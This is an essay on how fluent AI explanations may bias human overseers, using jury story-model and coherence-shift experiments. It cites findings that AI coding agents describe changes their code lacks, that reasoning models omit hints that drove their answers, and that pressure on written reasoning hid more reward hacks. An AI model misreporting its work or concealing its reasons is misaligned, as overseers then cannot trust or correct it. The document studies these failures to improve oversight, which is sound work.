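# How fluent AI explanations may trigger coherence shifts in human overseers

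## Overseers, explanations and the suspected error

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people called overseers check what AI systems produce or do, and must accept, reject or rate it. Overseers often work from the system's own explanation of its answer, and there is some reason to suspect that this explanation can distort the check. Psychologists have found, mostly in mock legal cases, that people judging conflicting evidence re-rate individual pieces in ways that fit the conclusion they are moving toward. They call this a coherence shift. If a well-written AI explanation causes the same shift in an overseer, the check becomes less independent, because the overseer starts to weigh the facts by how well they fit the answer those facts should test.

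### Who oversees AI systems, and why they get explanations

Some overseers work before a model is released. Raters compare or score its outputs, and developers use these judgments to train it, so a rater's mistake can carry over into the model's later behavior. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) raises a related worry about the reasons models write down. Training rewards reasons that satisfy human evaluators, and models become good at producing them, even when those reasons don't match what happened inside the model.

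Other overseers supervise AI agents, which take a goal, make a plan and carry it out with software tools. Passi and Singh (2026) describe this supervision in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. People set an agent's task and permissions beforehand, watch for failures while it runs, and reconstruct afterwards what it did. Passi and Singh consider approval prompts and pause buttons inadequate on their own, because a user who cannot tell what the agent has done does not know when to press them. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

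Overseers also include professionals who approve a recommendation and answer for it, such as a doctor with a suggested diagnosis or a lawyer with a drafted brief. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention the lawyers who filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had made up. This failure is usually called overreliance, which here means following an AI system when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, while trust is a state of mind. A doctor who distrusts the system but follows its wrong diagnosis to save time has still overrelied.

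An AI explanation is a text in which a model gives reasons for its answer, either before the answer (a "chain of thought") or after it. Overseers get these explanations because the output alone is often hard to judge. Several hundred changed lines of code show what an agent did but rarely why. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, describe agents' pull requests (proposed code changes, each with a written description) as largely black boxes, which leave reviewers to rely on the description. Reviewers relied on explanations before AI too, and *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) notes that those in ordinary software teams frequently reject working code that comes with too little explanation.

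Most of these descriptions at least resemble the code. Gong and colleagues scored 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them. When they classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the code did not contain. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, which suggests that reviewers catch many of the mismatches. But a description can score well and still be wrong about what caused a bug, because the score compares the description's length with the amount of code changed, the file types it mentions with those the agent touched, and its wording with the type of task.

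### Fluent, coherent, faithful, correct

Fluency is how easily people read and take in a text, whether or not it is true. Coherence is how well a set of claims fit together and support one another. A reader can judge both from the text alone, but needs other information to judge whether an explanation is faithful or correct. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the answer, and a correct one makes true claims about the world.

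Overseers can now learn almost nothing from an explanation's fluency, because almost every current model is fluent. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) scored models' comments on chess positions for grammar, clarity and readability, and separately for whether they used chess concepts appropriately. Every model was fluent, but one, Queen, scored poorly on concepts. Its developers suspect that it had learned to describe patterns that were not on the board.

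Coherence is a better sign, but it can also mislead. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune two kinds of software and explain their choices. Where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. Where they could observe a good deal, their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points, because they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations were coherent in both settings. The study covered only two domains, but the second result matters to anyone who approves repairs, since a correct diagnosis does not establish that the fault has been fixed.

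Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, how far an explanation convinces its reader, and faithfulness, how far it reflects the model's reasoning. An overseer who finds an explanation convincing has measured only its plausibility. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it can take to check faithfulness. Google's model Gemma-3-27B, asked to explain a short animation script, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' system renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. The names had misled the model, and finding this out required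 editing the prompt and running it again. Each such investigation took between 5 and 15 experiments. Few people with a queue of changes to approve will do that, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that even the compelling explanations their own system produces are often likely to be partly wrong.

A model's stated reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their "thinking" at length before the answer that the user sees. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the thinking and the visible answer in these cases for words tied to the hint. Such words appeared in the thinking but not the answer in 55.4% of cases,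 and in neither in another 11.8%. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have found no mention of the hint about two-thirds of the time.

These figures are rough. A search for words such as "pattern" or "source" will count some unrelated uses and miss paraphrases, and exam questions with planted hints are very different from ordinary work. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the thinking also varied across models, from 19.6% to 94.7%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used language models to judge the written reasoning of the same 12 systems and found that the share acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact rate is uncertain, but omission is common enough that an overseer cannot assume the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

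Training can make the omission worse. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety report on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a good training score without doing the task as intended) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, that share stayed about the same.

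### A payments bug

In an invented example, an online shop has been charging some customers twice. A coding agent investigates, changes the code and submits the change with an explanation. According to the explanation, the checkout program resent a payment request whenever the payment company was slow to reply, and the company treated the repeat as a new purchase. The agent's change gives every repeat the same identifier as the original request, so the company can recognize it and charge the card only once. The explanation is easy to follow, each step leads to the next, and programmers know this kind of fault well. An engineer must now approve or reject the change.

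The engineer has four facts to go on. The automated tests pass, and the rate of payment errors fell after a trial release. Both facts favor approval. The other two count against it. One customer still reports a double charge, and a colleague has found a second code path (another route through the program) that can also charge a card.

None of these four facts is decisive. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and the error rate may have dropped because fewer people were shopping. The customer may be seeing a temporary card hold that will disappear in a few days. Live orders may never take the second path. A careful engineer could reasonably treat any of these facts as strong or weak evidence, and psychologists have looked for the coherence shift under that kind of uncertainty.

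### The coherence shift and three other errors

A coherence shift occurs when a person's ratings of individual pieces of evidence move toward agreement with the conclusion they are reaching. To detect one, researchers need an isolated rating, which the person gives to a piece of evidence before seeing the case it belongs to. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) collected isolated ratings from students, then showed them a legal dispute and asked for a verdict. When the students rated the arguments again, their ratings had moved toward the verdict.

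This is an error because the inference runs from the conclusion back to the evidence. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, state the norm that reasoning should run from evidence to conclusion and never back. They also regard the underlying mental process as useful on the whole, since it lets people reach a decision when cues conflict. For an overseer, however, this backward inference is a problem because the evidence is there to test the conclusion.

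Overseers also make other errors, and these can lead to bad approvals that look the same from outside. The engineer might approve the change because it comes from an AI system and such systems are usually right. Researchers call a general tendency of this kind automation bias. It can leave the engineer's view of the evidence unchanged, so the engineer may concede that the customer's complaint is strong evidence and defer to the agent anyway. The "AI" label may also matter less than people suppose. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) revisits an experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people advice under a human or an AI label, and finds that the two groups revised their beliefs in similar ways. That evidence is only suggestive, but a coherence shift should not depend on the label in any case, and an equally tidy account from a colleague might trigger one just as well.

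Or the engineer might never open the customer's complaint. This kind of neglect does happen. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. But in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants used the underlying evidence roughly two-thirds of the time and the AI's verdict about two-fifths of the time. A person has to take in the evidence before its apparent strength can shift, so a log showing that the engineer opened the complaint would rule out neglect but not a coherence shift.

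The third alternative, persuasion by new facts, need not be an error. Suppose the agent's explanation includes a record showing that the customer's second charge came before the trial release. The complaint then has less bearing on whether the fix works, and the engineer should give it less weight. It is suspicious if the complaint looks weaker even though nothing in the explanation concerns that charge.

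Decisions can change without new facts. In the stock-choice experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants and the AI had the same information, and the AI's recommendation stayed fixed. The AI only reframed its argument around each participant's circumstances, yet participants' decisions moved toward the recommendation. Participants who thought the advice less correct moved more. This result is about decisions, so it doesn't show whether participants also came to see the facts differently. Real explanations, unlike those in the experiment, mix framing with new claims. The agent's account of repeated requests, for example, is new information, so an overseer is right to revise their judgment somewhat in response.

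Suppose the engineer reads the explanation and approves the change. The explanation may have changed only the verdict, or it may also have changed how strong each fact looks. If it changed only the verdict, the customer's complaint and the second code path worry the engineer as much as before, but the explanation outweighs them. The engineer then has reason to ask somebody to look at the second path the next morning. If it also changed how the facts look, the complaint now looks like a customer's confusion, the second path looks like dead code, and the passing tests seem more thorough than they did an hour earlier, so nothing seems left to follow up.

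These two engineers would look the same in a record of approvals. Experiments on AI explanations have mostly measured whether people accept the system's answer, which has the same limitation. To tell the engineers apart, someone would have to ask each of them to rate the strength of every fact before reading the explanation and again afterward. Researchers have collected such ratings in mock legal cases, but nobody appears to have published them for people who read AI explanations.

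## How people turn evidence into a story, and what a supplied story changes

The engineer with the payments bug has to make one decision from four facts that support different conclusions. Jurors face the same problem on a larger scale. The best-known account of how they solve it is the story model, developed by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie in the 1980s. In this account, jurors build a causal story from the evidence, rather than adding it up item by item, and compare that story with the verdicts open to them. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, argue that people then base the decision on this summary of the evidence rather than on the evidence itself. If they are right, whoever writes the summary has a good deal of influence over the decision, and an AI explanation gives people a summary they did not write.

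### From testimony to verdict

Jurors hear a lot of evidence, one witness at a time and out of sequence. The evidence has gaps, and the meaning of one statement often depends on several others. Jurors make sense of it by building a story from the testimony, what they know about similar events, and a general expectation that stories contain an event that starts things off, a person who forms a goal and acts on it, and consequences. They fill gaps in the testimony themselves. For example, if no witness explained why the defendant was carrying a knife, most jurors will come up with a reason.

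Jurors must also learn what the possible verdicts mean. In a criminal trial the judge defines them, usually once and at the end. Pennington and Hastie think that jurors remember each verdict as a list of required features covering the person's identity, state of mind, circumstances and actions. Jurors often get these lists wrong. One self-defense instruction required the defendant to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Mock jurors used their story of the events to interpret this rule, which they were supposed to apply to the story. Hastie and Pennington report in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that they imagined what the defendant should have done before the fight. Many decided that he should never have been there and had therefore lost the right to claim self-defense, which is legally wrong.

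Finally, jurors match the story to a verdict. They might decide, for instance, whether a man "pinned against a wall" in their story was "unable to escape" in the legal sense. If the story lacks a required feature, they should acquit. In practice, the matching can be loose. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, asked 20 students to think aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative of the events and three on the legal requirements. Only one of the 20 fully considered every requirement in the judge's instructions.

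### What makes a story convincing

A juror may build more than one story and have to choose between them. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), an essay on the Simpson murder trial, Hastie and Pennington describe the tests they think jurors use. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. A story is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor the evidence the juror believes, plausible if it resembles what the juror thinks usually happens, and complete if no expected part, such as a motive, is missing. It is unique if no other coherent story is available. A juror may still accept a story with poor coverage or a good alternative, but will be less sure of it.

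Hastie and Pennington use "coherence" to mean consistency, plausibility and completeness. This is somewhat broader than how well the claims fit one another, because plausibility also depends on the listener. Simpson's lawyers argued that a racist detective had planted blood evidence. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to know of police misconduct from their own or their families' experience, and Hastie and Pennington suggest that this made the story more believable to them. The two groups could have heard the same testimony and disagreed about which story was coherent. Hastie and Pennington made this interpretation after the verdict and call it speculative.

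These tests mostly concern the story rather than the sources of its parts. Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too much weight to consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. They present this more as a consequence of the model than as something they measured. They did give two of their cases to four trial judges, who spent much more time than the mock jurors on credibility and on the links between evidence and conclusion, but four judges are too few to establish a difference. In *That's not the whole story*, Connor Desai and Lagnado raise the more basic objection that the model does not specify how people assess a witness's credibility or how that assessment affects the story. This makes it hard to derive from the model when jurors underweight credibility, or by how much.

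### The same evidence in a different order

Pennington and Hastie's early studies established that jurors tell stories, but not that the stories produce the verdicts. *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986) reports interviews with people recruited from jury pools who had decided a murder case. People who chose different verdicts had built different stories, although they understood the possible verdicts in much the same way. Interviews encourage people to tell stories, so the next study, described in Kluwe's *The Influence of Racial and Crime Stereotypes on Jurors' Representations of Trial* (2015), used a memory test. Participants read 119 items of evidence, gave a verdict and then picked out the sentences they had seen. They were better at recognizing sentences that belonged to the story behind their verdict, but they also falsely recognized more sentences that fit that story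 and had never been in the case. So people build stories without being asked to, but they might still have decided first and built the story afterward to justify the decision.

To rule that out, Pennington and Hastie had to change how easy a story was to build and see whether verdicts followed. They first reported this experiment in 1987 and published it in full in 1988. The participants were 130 college students, who heard a tape-recorded summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defense. It had 50 sentences of prosecution evidence, followed by 50 of defense evidence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the trial. The content was the same in every condition. These are the shares of students who voted to convict:

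| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

Each side did better when its evidence came in story order, and the students also rated that side's case as stronger. The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order than when only the defense's was. The students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident. This surprised the researchers, who had expected confidence to be highest when only one side had a good story, since a story's uniqueness is supposed to raise confidence.

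The researchers chose the order, so the verdicts cannot have caused it, which answers the worry about justification after the fact. Story order might still have helped for a simpler reason, such as memory, because people might forget more of a jumbled case. In experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easy the stories were to build, and the verdicts again changed, although people remembered the evidence equally well in every condition. Fluency is harder to rule out, because evidence in story order is also easier to follow. These experiments do not separate the effect of easy reading from the effect of a clear causal structure, and a typical AI explanation has both.

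The 1992 experiments also showed that the ease of building a story changed how strongly evidence about a witness's credibility affected the verdict. According to Kluwe, story order had its usual effect on verdicts even when the witness had very little credibility. Both results suggest that the weight jurors give to credibility depends on the story, and that they do not first assess the source and then build a story from the evidence they still trust.

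It is uncertain how far these results extend beyond the laboratory, and the size of the order effect is much less certain than its direction. The order experiment used students and a single case. If the four groups were of equal size, each had about 32 people, so one person's vote changed a group's result by about three percentage points. The students decided alone, without deliberating as real jurors do, and their verdicts had no consequences for a real defendant. Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that they studied mainly typical criminal cases, and none that provoked strong emotion or prejudice. However, their work with citizens called for jury duty found that nearly all of them reasoned through stories, so the basic habit is not limited to students.

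### Judging step by step or at the end

People do not always build a story. The other 1992 experiments varied when participants had to give their opinion. Those who gave one judgment at the end behaved as the story model predicts, but those who judged after each item used a simpler procedure called anchoring and adjustment, keeping a running estimate and moving it up or down with each new fact. The engineer might start at 50% confidence in the fix, go to 65% after the tests pass and drop to 55% on reading the customer's complaint. This procedure doesn't require working out how the facts are connected. Kluwe reports that people who judged after each block of testimony fit the story model, while Pennington and Hastie, in their own summary, seem to class them with those who adjusted a running estimate.

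A recent pair of experiments compared judging evidence item by item with judging it in sets. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two infant sons. Each side had four items of evidence. One group judged the probability of guilt after every item, and the other only after each complete set of four. In the first group, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defense did, and verdicts also favored the side that spoke last. In the group that judged whole sets, the order of the two sides made no reliable difference.

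Qiao and Lagnado kept each side's case intact and switched which came first, whereas Pennington and Hastie rearranged the sentences within each case. Which side spoke last should not much affect a person who waits and builds a story, but whether a side's evidence arrived as a story should still matter a lot.

Qiao and Lagnado also checked whether people weighed the evidence as heavily as they said it deserved. Participants estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if not. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of guilt are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those two estimates. For example, if someone starts at 50%, or even odds, and thinks a piece of evidence is 60% likely under guilt and 30% likely under innocence, the odds become two to one, or about 67%. Step-by-step judgments stayed close to the calculated values, but judgments of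 whole sets sometimes differed from them. When the defense evidence came last, people put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, although their own estimates implied 63%.

In a second experiment, the 93 participants included in the analysis judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a block. The advantage of speaking last disappeared. The gap between stated and implied probabilities recurred, at 55% against 70% when the defense went last.

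So judging in steps keeps the weight people give each fact close to their own rating of it, but gives extra influence to whichever fact comes last. Qiao and Lagnado did not record the stories people built, so they can only suggest that story-building explains the difference, and with groups of about 40 people, they could easily have missed a small order effect. People also rated the evidence after they had started on the case, so their ratings may have moved toward the emerging verdict, as Holyoak and Simon found in their study of a legal dispute. Judgments based on shifted ratings would still agree with Bayes' rule, so that agreement can't rule out such a shift.

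### When somebody else supplies the story

Jurors rarely build a story from scratch, because the lawyers offer them stories. Hastie (2008) reports that verdicts more often agree with a story when a lawyer lays it out in the opening statement, before any evidence is presented. But in a study by McKenzie, Lee and Chen that Hastie cites, a weak defense story led to more guilty verdicts than no defense story. Similarly, an overseer who asks an AI system for an alternative explanation and gets a weak one may well become more confident in the first explanation.

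Lawyers present evidence along with stories, so the effect of the story alone is hard to isolate in a trial. Barron and Fries (2024) designed an experiment to isolate it in *Narrative Persuasion*. Participants played either investors or financial advisers. Both saw the same ten-year record of a company's successes and failures, and both knew that a change of chief executive at some point had changed the company's chance of success. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the new chief executive, and earned more for being accurate. The adviser sent a message with three parts: the year of the change, the chance of success before it and the chance after it. Only the last part mattered to the investor's task, and the other two served as the explanation. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, some if it was optimistic and some if it was pessimistic.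 Investors did not know which type of adviser they had.

A worked example, with numbers close to one that Barron and Fries use, makes the method clear. Suppose the company succeeded in one of its first three years, in all of the next three and in two of the last four. In truth the chief executive changed after year 6, and the chance of success was two-thirds before and one-half after. An adviser who wants an optimistic investor can move the change to year 3 and put the chances at one-third before and five-sevenths, about 71%, after. Each account can then be scored by the probability it gives to the record that both people can see:

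- True account: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.0014
- Adviser's account: (1/3) × (2/3)² × (5/7)⁵ × (2/7)² ≈ 0.0022

The false account fits the record about 1.6 times better than the truth because the adviser saw the record first and then chose a date to suit it. In the rule Barron and Fries took from earlier theoretical work, an investor adopts whichever account fits best. An investor who follows this rule will end up too optimistic, and no fact in the record will look wrong.

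Real advisers did adjust the supporting parts of the message in this way, and it misled investors. Those with a self-interested adviser ended up further from the truth than those whose adviser wanted them to be accurate, even when the adviser knew nothing beyond the shared record. In one round, investors chose between the true account and one written by an adviser, and picked the adviser's 49% of the time. With only ten years of data, a false account can fit better than the true one, so someone who compares the two honestly will sometimes choose wrongly, and the 49% figure shouldn't be read as simple gullibility. The mistake is to treat a good fit as independent support when the adviser had seen the data and could fit the account to it.

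Competition helped somewhat. When advisers had to compete against a better-fitting account, their own accounts fitted better and were less biased. Barron and Fries also tried three changes that might have protected investors, but none moved the average investor closer to the truth. They have since registered a follow-up, *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), in which some investors state their beliefs before hearing the advice and others learn how the adviser is paid. Batmanov and Galaty (2026) have registered a related study, *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, which aims to separate the effect of new information from that of a new interpretation.

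Barron and Fries tested whether adding reasons to a claim makes people believe it more by comparing investors who received only the adviser's prediction with investors who also received the explanation. Predictions with good explanations persuaded more than predictions with bad ones. "Good" here means that the explanation fitted the record, so the result doesn't show that just any explanation will persuade people. Someone who can see the data will notice an explanation that fits it poorly, so the danger comes from explanations that fit the data but are still wrong.

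Sieck cites studies in which students learned more when they explained examples to themselves, and others in which writing a justification for a choice improved the choice. One possible reason is that putting thoughts into words makes people look harder for relevant information. This benefit goes to the person who does the explaining, so an overseer may miss it when an AI system writes the explanation.

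### The work an AI explanation does, and the checks it leaves

The agent's explanation of the payments bug already puts the events in causal order and connects the code change to them, so the engineer does not have to build a story as a juror would. There is also little matching left to do, since an explanation that ends with the fault repaired leads directly to approval. The engineer still has to do the equivalent of learning the verdicts, which here means knowing what a change must achieve to be approved. The standard should be that customers are no longer charged twice, but after reading about repeated requests, the engineer may settle for a fix that handles repeated requests. Mock jurors made much the same mistake when they interpreted the self-defense rule through the story.

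The engineer's situation also resembles the cell of Pennington and Hastie's table in which the prosecution evidence was in story order and the defense evidence was jumbled. In that cell, 78% of the students voted to convict. The engineer receives the case for approval in story order, but the case against it is split between a support ticket and a colleague's message, and nobody has put those two facts into a story. This is an analogy, and a taped murder case differs greatly from a code review. But the explanation has more power than the tape in one respect, because Pennington and Hastie only reordered sentences, while an AI system also selects which facts to include.

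A careful reader can tell whether the explanation is consistent, and an experienced engineer can also judge whether it is plausible. Coverage is harder to judge, because the text gives no sign of what it leaves out. The engineer needs a separate list of facts to notice that the explanation never mentions the second code path. To test uniqueness, someone has to come up with a rival story, such as that the second path charges the card by itself and the error rate fell only because fewer people were shopping. It also helps to ask whether customers would still have been charged twice if the checkout program had never repeated a request. Seven of Hastie's 20 students asked a question of this form about the company's conduct without prompting, so ordinary people can do it, though most of the students did not.

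The engineer should also check the credibility of the sources separately, by finding out who wrote the tests that passed and whether the error rate comes from the company's own records or only from the agent's summary. Hastie and Pennington expect jurors to neglect this check, but it is the one most likely to catch the invented changes that Gong and colleagues found in agents' descriptions.

Not every overseer will reason like a juror. In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), Pennington and Hastie apply their model to doctors, who build a causal account of how a patient became ill, and mention engineers' mental models of circuits as a similar case. They expect people to build stories when they face an unfamiliar choice and do not yet know which facts matter. They do not expect it in routine diagnosis, where an expert recognizes a familiar pattern at once, or where a few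 independent facts bear on a single question that the person knew in advance. So a rater who scores hundreds of short answers a day probably builds no stories, and an engineer who has fixed the same bug ten times may not either. If Pennington and Hastie are right, a supplied story should have the most influence over the overseers who are least able to come up with an alternative.

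## How ratings of the evidence move toward the verdict

Pennington and Hastie showed that a story can change the verdict, but they did not show whether it also changes how strong each fact looks. Holyoak and Simon's study of a legal dispute is the best starting point for that question, since most later work on the coherence shift uses their method.

### Quest against Smith

Their case was invented. Quest, a software company, had been losing money and falling behind its competitors. Jack Smith, an unhappy shareholder, posted a message on an online bulletin board for investors, calling the company a sham and its situation hopeless. Within days the stock fell 35%, and two weeks later Quest filed for bankruptcy. It then emerged that Quest had been a month away from launching a promising new product, which it had kept secret. Quest sued Smith for libel, and the two sides disagreed on six points:

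| Point | Quest's argument | Smith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | The message was unfounded | The message was accurate |
| **Cause** | The message brought the company down | Poor performance brought it down |
| **Motive** | Smith was vindictive | Smith wanted to protect other investors |
| **Regulation** | Smith broke a company rule about warning managers first | Smith complied with the rule |
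| **Speech** | The law should regulate the internet | Free exchange online is a vital social need |
| **Analogy** | A bulletin board is like a newspaper, which is open to libel claims | It is like a telephone system, which is not |

The participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They first gave isolated ratings, marking their agreement on a scale from −5 to 5 in response to short, seemingly unrelated questions, each about a different company, person or policy. After a few minutes on an unrelated puzzle, they read the Quest case in the role of an appeals judge, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. They could look back at the case while deciding.

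Holyoak and Simon converted every rating into a score for support of Quest. For example, a student who strongly agreed that Smith's message was well-founded scored −5 on truth. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the case was about as balanced as intended. Average support for Quest's arguments rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who chose Quest and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who chose Smith. The gap between the groups grew from 0.57 to 2.98, and ratings on all six points of the case moved toward the verdict.

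This widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Holyoak and Simon sorted the students by verdict afterward. If each student had read the case, formed a fresh opinion on each point separately, and voted for the side that came out ahead, those who voted for Quest would still have had higher final scores for Quest than those who voted for Smith. Their isolated ratings were about other companies and people, so they would have predicted the vote less well. The gap would therefore have grown without anyone reasoning backward from the verdict.

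The correlations are harder to explain that way. If the students had judged each point separately, a student's rating of one point should do little to predict their rating of another. That was roughly true of the isolated ratings. Of the 21 possible pairs among the six points and the verdict, only 2 had a significant positive correlation at the start. After the verdict, 20 did. Without the pairs that include the verdict, the count rose from 1 of 15 to 14 of 15.

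Some of these correlations are reasonable. A student who is impressed by Quest's losses has grounds to think both that Smith's message was accurate and that poor performance caused the collapse. But whether the message caused the collapse has no bearing on whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper, and students' scores on those two points still correlated at −0.30 at first and 0.53 after the verdict. In the isolated ratings, students mildly agreed with both analogies, and those who liked one tended slightly to like the other. By the end, the correlation between the two analogies was −0.65, and each group favored the one that helped its side.

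### Before the decision or after it

The psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people re-evaluate their options only after committing to one, to feel more comfortable with their choice. If the coherence shift worked like that, it would come too late to affect the decision.

To test this, Holyoak and Simon had some students rate the arguments an extra time, between the isolated ratings and the verdict. These students learned that a respected judge was about to rule on a similar case and that they should wait for that ruling before deciding. They stated which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. After hearing that the judge was ill, they reached a verdict and rated the arguments again. The scores had already separated at the interim test and did not reliably change afterward.

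Of the 30 students who took the interim test, six changed sides before the verdict, and Holyoak and Simon left them out of the main analysis. Three of the six switched from Quest to Smith even though their final ratings still favored Quest by about two points on average. Six people are too few to analyze, but leaving them out makes the overall pattern look tidier.

A more serious objection is that stating a leaning is already a small commitment. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, reran the experiment with 50 students and asked half of them for their leaning only after they had rated the arguments. The shift was the same in both groups.

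These students still knew that they would have to decide eventually, so two further experiments removed even that expectation. In one, students read the case believing that they were in a memory study and should try to remember the arguments. In the other, some expected to explain the arguments to another student, some expected to receive more information later, and a comparison group played the judge as before. Nobody outside the comparison group heard anything about a verdict until they had finished the interim ratings. The table gives the gap in average support for Quest between students who ended up on opposite sides:

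| What students were doing at the interim test | Students analyzed | Isolated ratings | Interim test | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging, but told to wait | 47 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorizing the arguments | 120 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Judging, preparing to explain, or awaiting more information | 157 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

In each experiment, 74% to 82% of the growth in the gap had occurred by the interim test. The three groups in the last row did not differ reliably, although Simon and colleagues had expected, based on earlier research, a larger shift in people preparing to explain the case than in people waiting for information. The researchers suggest that the case was complicated enough to make everyone think hard about it.

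Most of the students had effectively taken a side by the interim test, including those who thought they were memorizing a text. Across the three experiments, only 17 of 341 students gave a verdict that differed from the leaning they reported at that test. So the shift in ratings comes before people commit themselves to a decision, but it may not come before they have a preference. The memory experiment also shows that people can develop that preference without being asked for one.

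If the same holds for AI explanations, an overseer can't avoid the shift by reading the explanation "just to understand it" and leaving the judgment for later. The engineer with the payments bug might open the agent's explanation only to learn what the code does, and by the end find the customer's complaint less worrying. This is an inference from a libel case, which differs from AI oversight in a major way. The students read arguments for both sides and nobody recommended a verdict, so each student's shift went in a direction the student chose, whereas an AI explanation already favors one conclusion.

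### When the experimenter chooses the verdict

The experiments described so far do not establish whether the verdict influenced the ratings. Some students may have come to like Smith as they read, and that liking could have both raised their opinion of all his arguments and decided their vote. To show that a conclusion changes the ratings, researchers have to give people a conclusion they did not reach themselves.

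*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) reports five studies built around a factually complex legal case. In the last study, the researchers assigned participants to a verdict, and the assignment strongly affected how participants evaluated the evidence. Because participants had not chosen their side, their earlier opinions cannot explain the difference. Holyoak and Simon also provide causal evidence from a third experiment, in which changing Smith's reputation shifted students' ratings of unrelated points.

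The assignment study comes closest to the situation of an overseer who receives an answer and then looks at the evidence, but in the study an experimenter assigns the verdict, whereas an AI system gives reasons for its answer and the overseer is free to reject it. Someone assigned a verdict might also rate the evidence as an advocate for that verdict would, without privately finding the evidence any stronger.

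The other four studies in the set tested whether the shift depends on particular conditions. Changing the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof (how sure a juror must be before convicting) altered how many people reached each verdict, but not the pattern of the shift. The pattern was also similar among people with different attitudes. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their evaluation of the facts changed to match, which had not happened with the three students who switched from Quest to Smith.

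A company worried about bad approvals might tell its reviewers to approve a change only when they are very sure of it. That would probably reduce approvals, but if the result on the standard of proof carries over to oversight, the reviewers' reading of the evidence would still drift toward whichever conclusion they were forming.

### How good a baseline is an isolated rating?

All these comparisons start from the isolated rating, whose most obvious weakness is that it may already predict the verdict. In Holyoak and Simon's experiment, the initial gap of 0.57 points narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Most of the gap came from a single question, whether the law ought to regulate communications over the internet. Students who later sided with Quest rated it 1.96 on average, and those who later sided with Smith rated it −1.09. The initial gap was statistically reliable in two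 of the three experiments by Simon, Pham and colleagues.

So some students began with a view that favored one side, and it is proper for such a view to influence a verdict. But initial views can't explain the whole gap, because it roughly tripled in those two experiments, and a large gap also appeared in the third, which had no reliable gap at the start.

Another problem is that the wording of some questions changed. Students rated identical statements about speech before and after the case, but the later statements about the analogies added a legal conclusion. The newspaper statement added that messages "thus can give rise to a claim of libel", and the telephone statement added that they cannot. A student who thought that a bulletin board resembles a newspaper, but that nobody should have to pay damages for a post on one, could agree with the early newspaper statement and disagree with the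 later one without changing their mind. Ratings of the two analogies moved apart more than those of any other pair of opposing statements in Holyoak and Simon's experiment, and the wording may have contributed to this.

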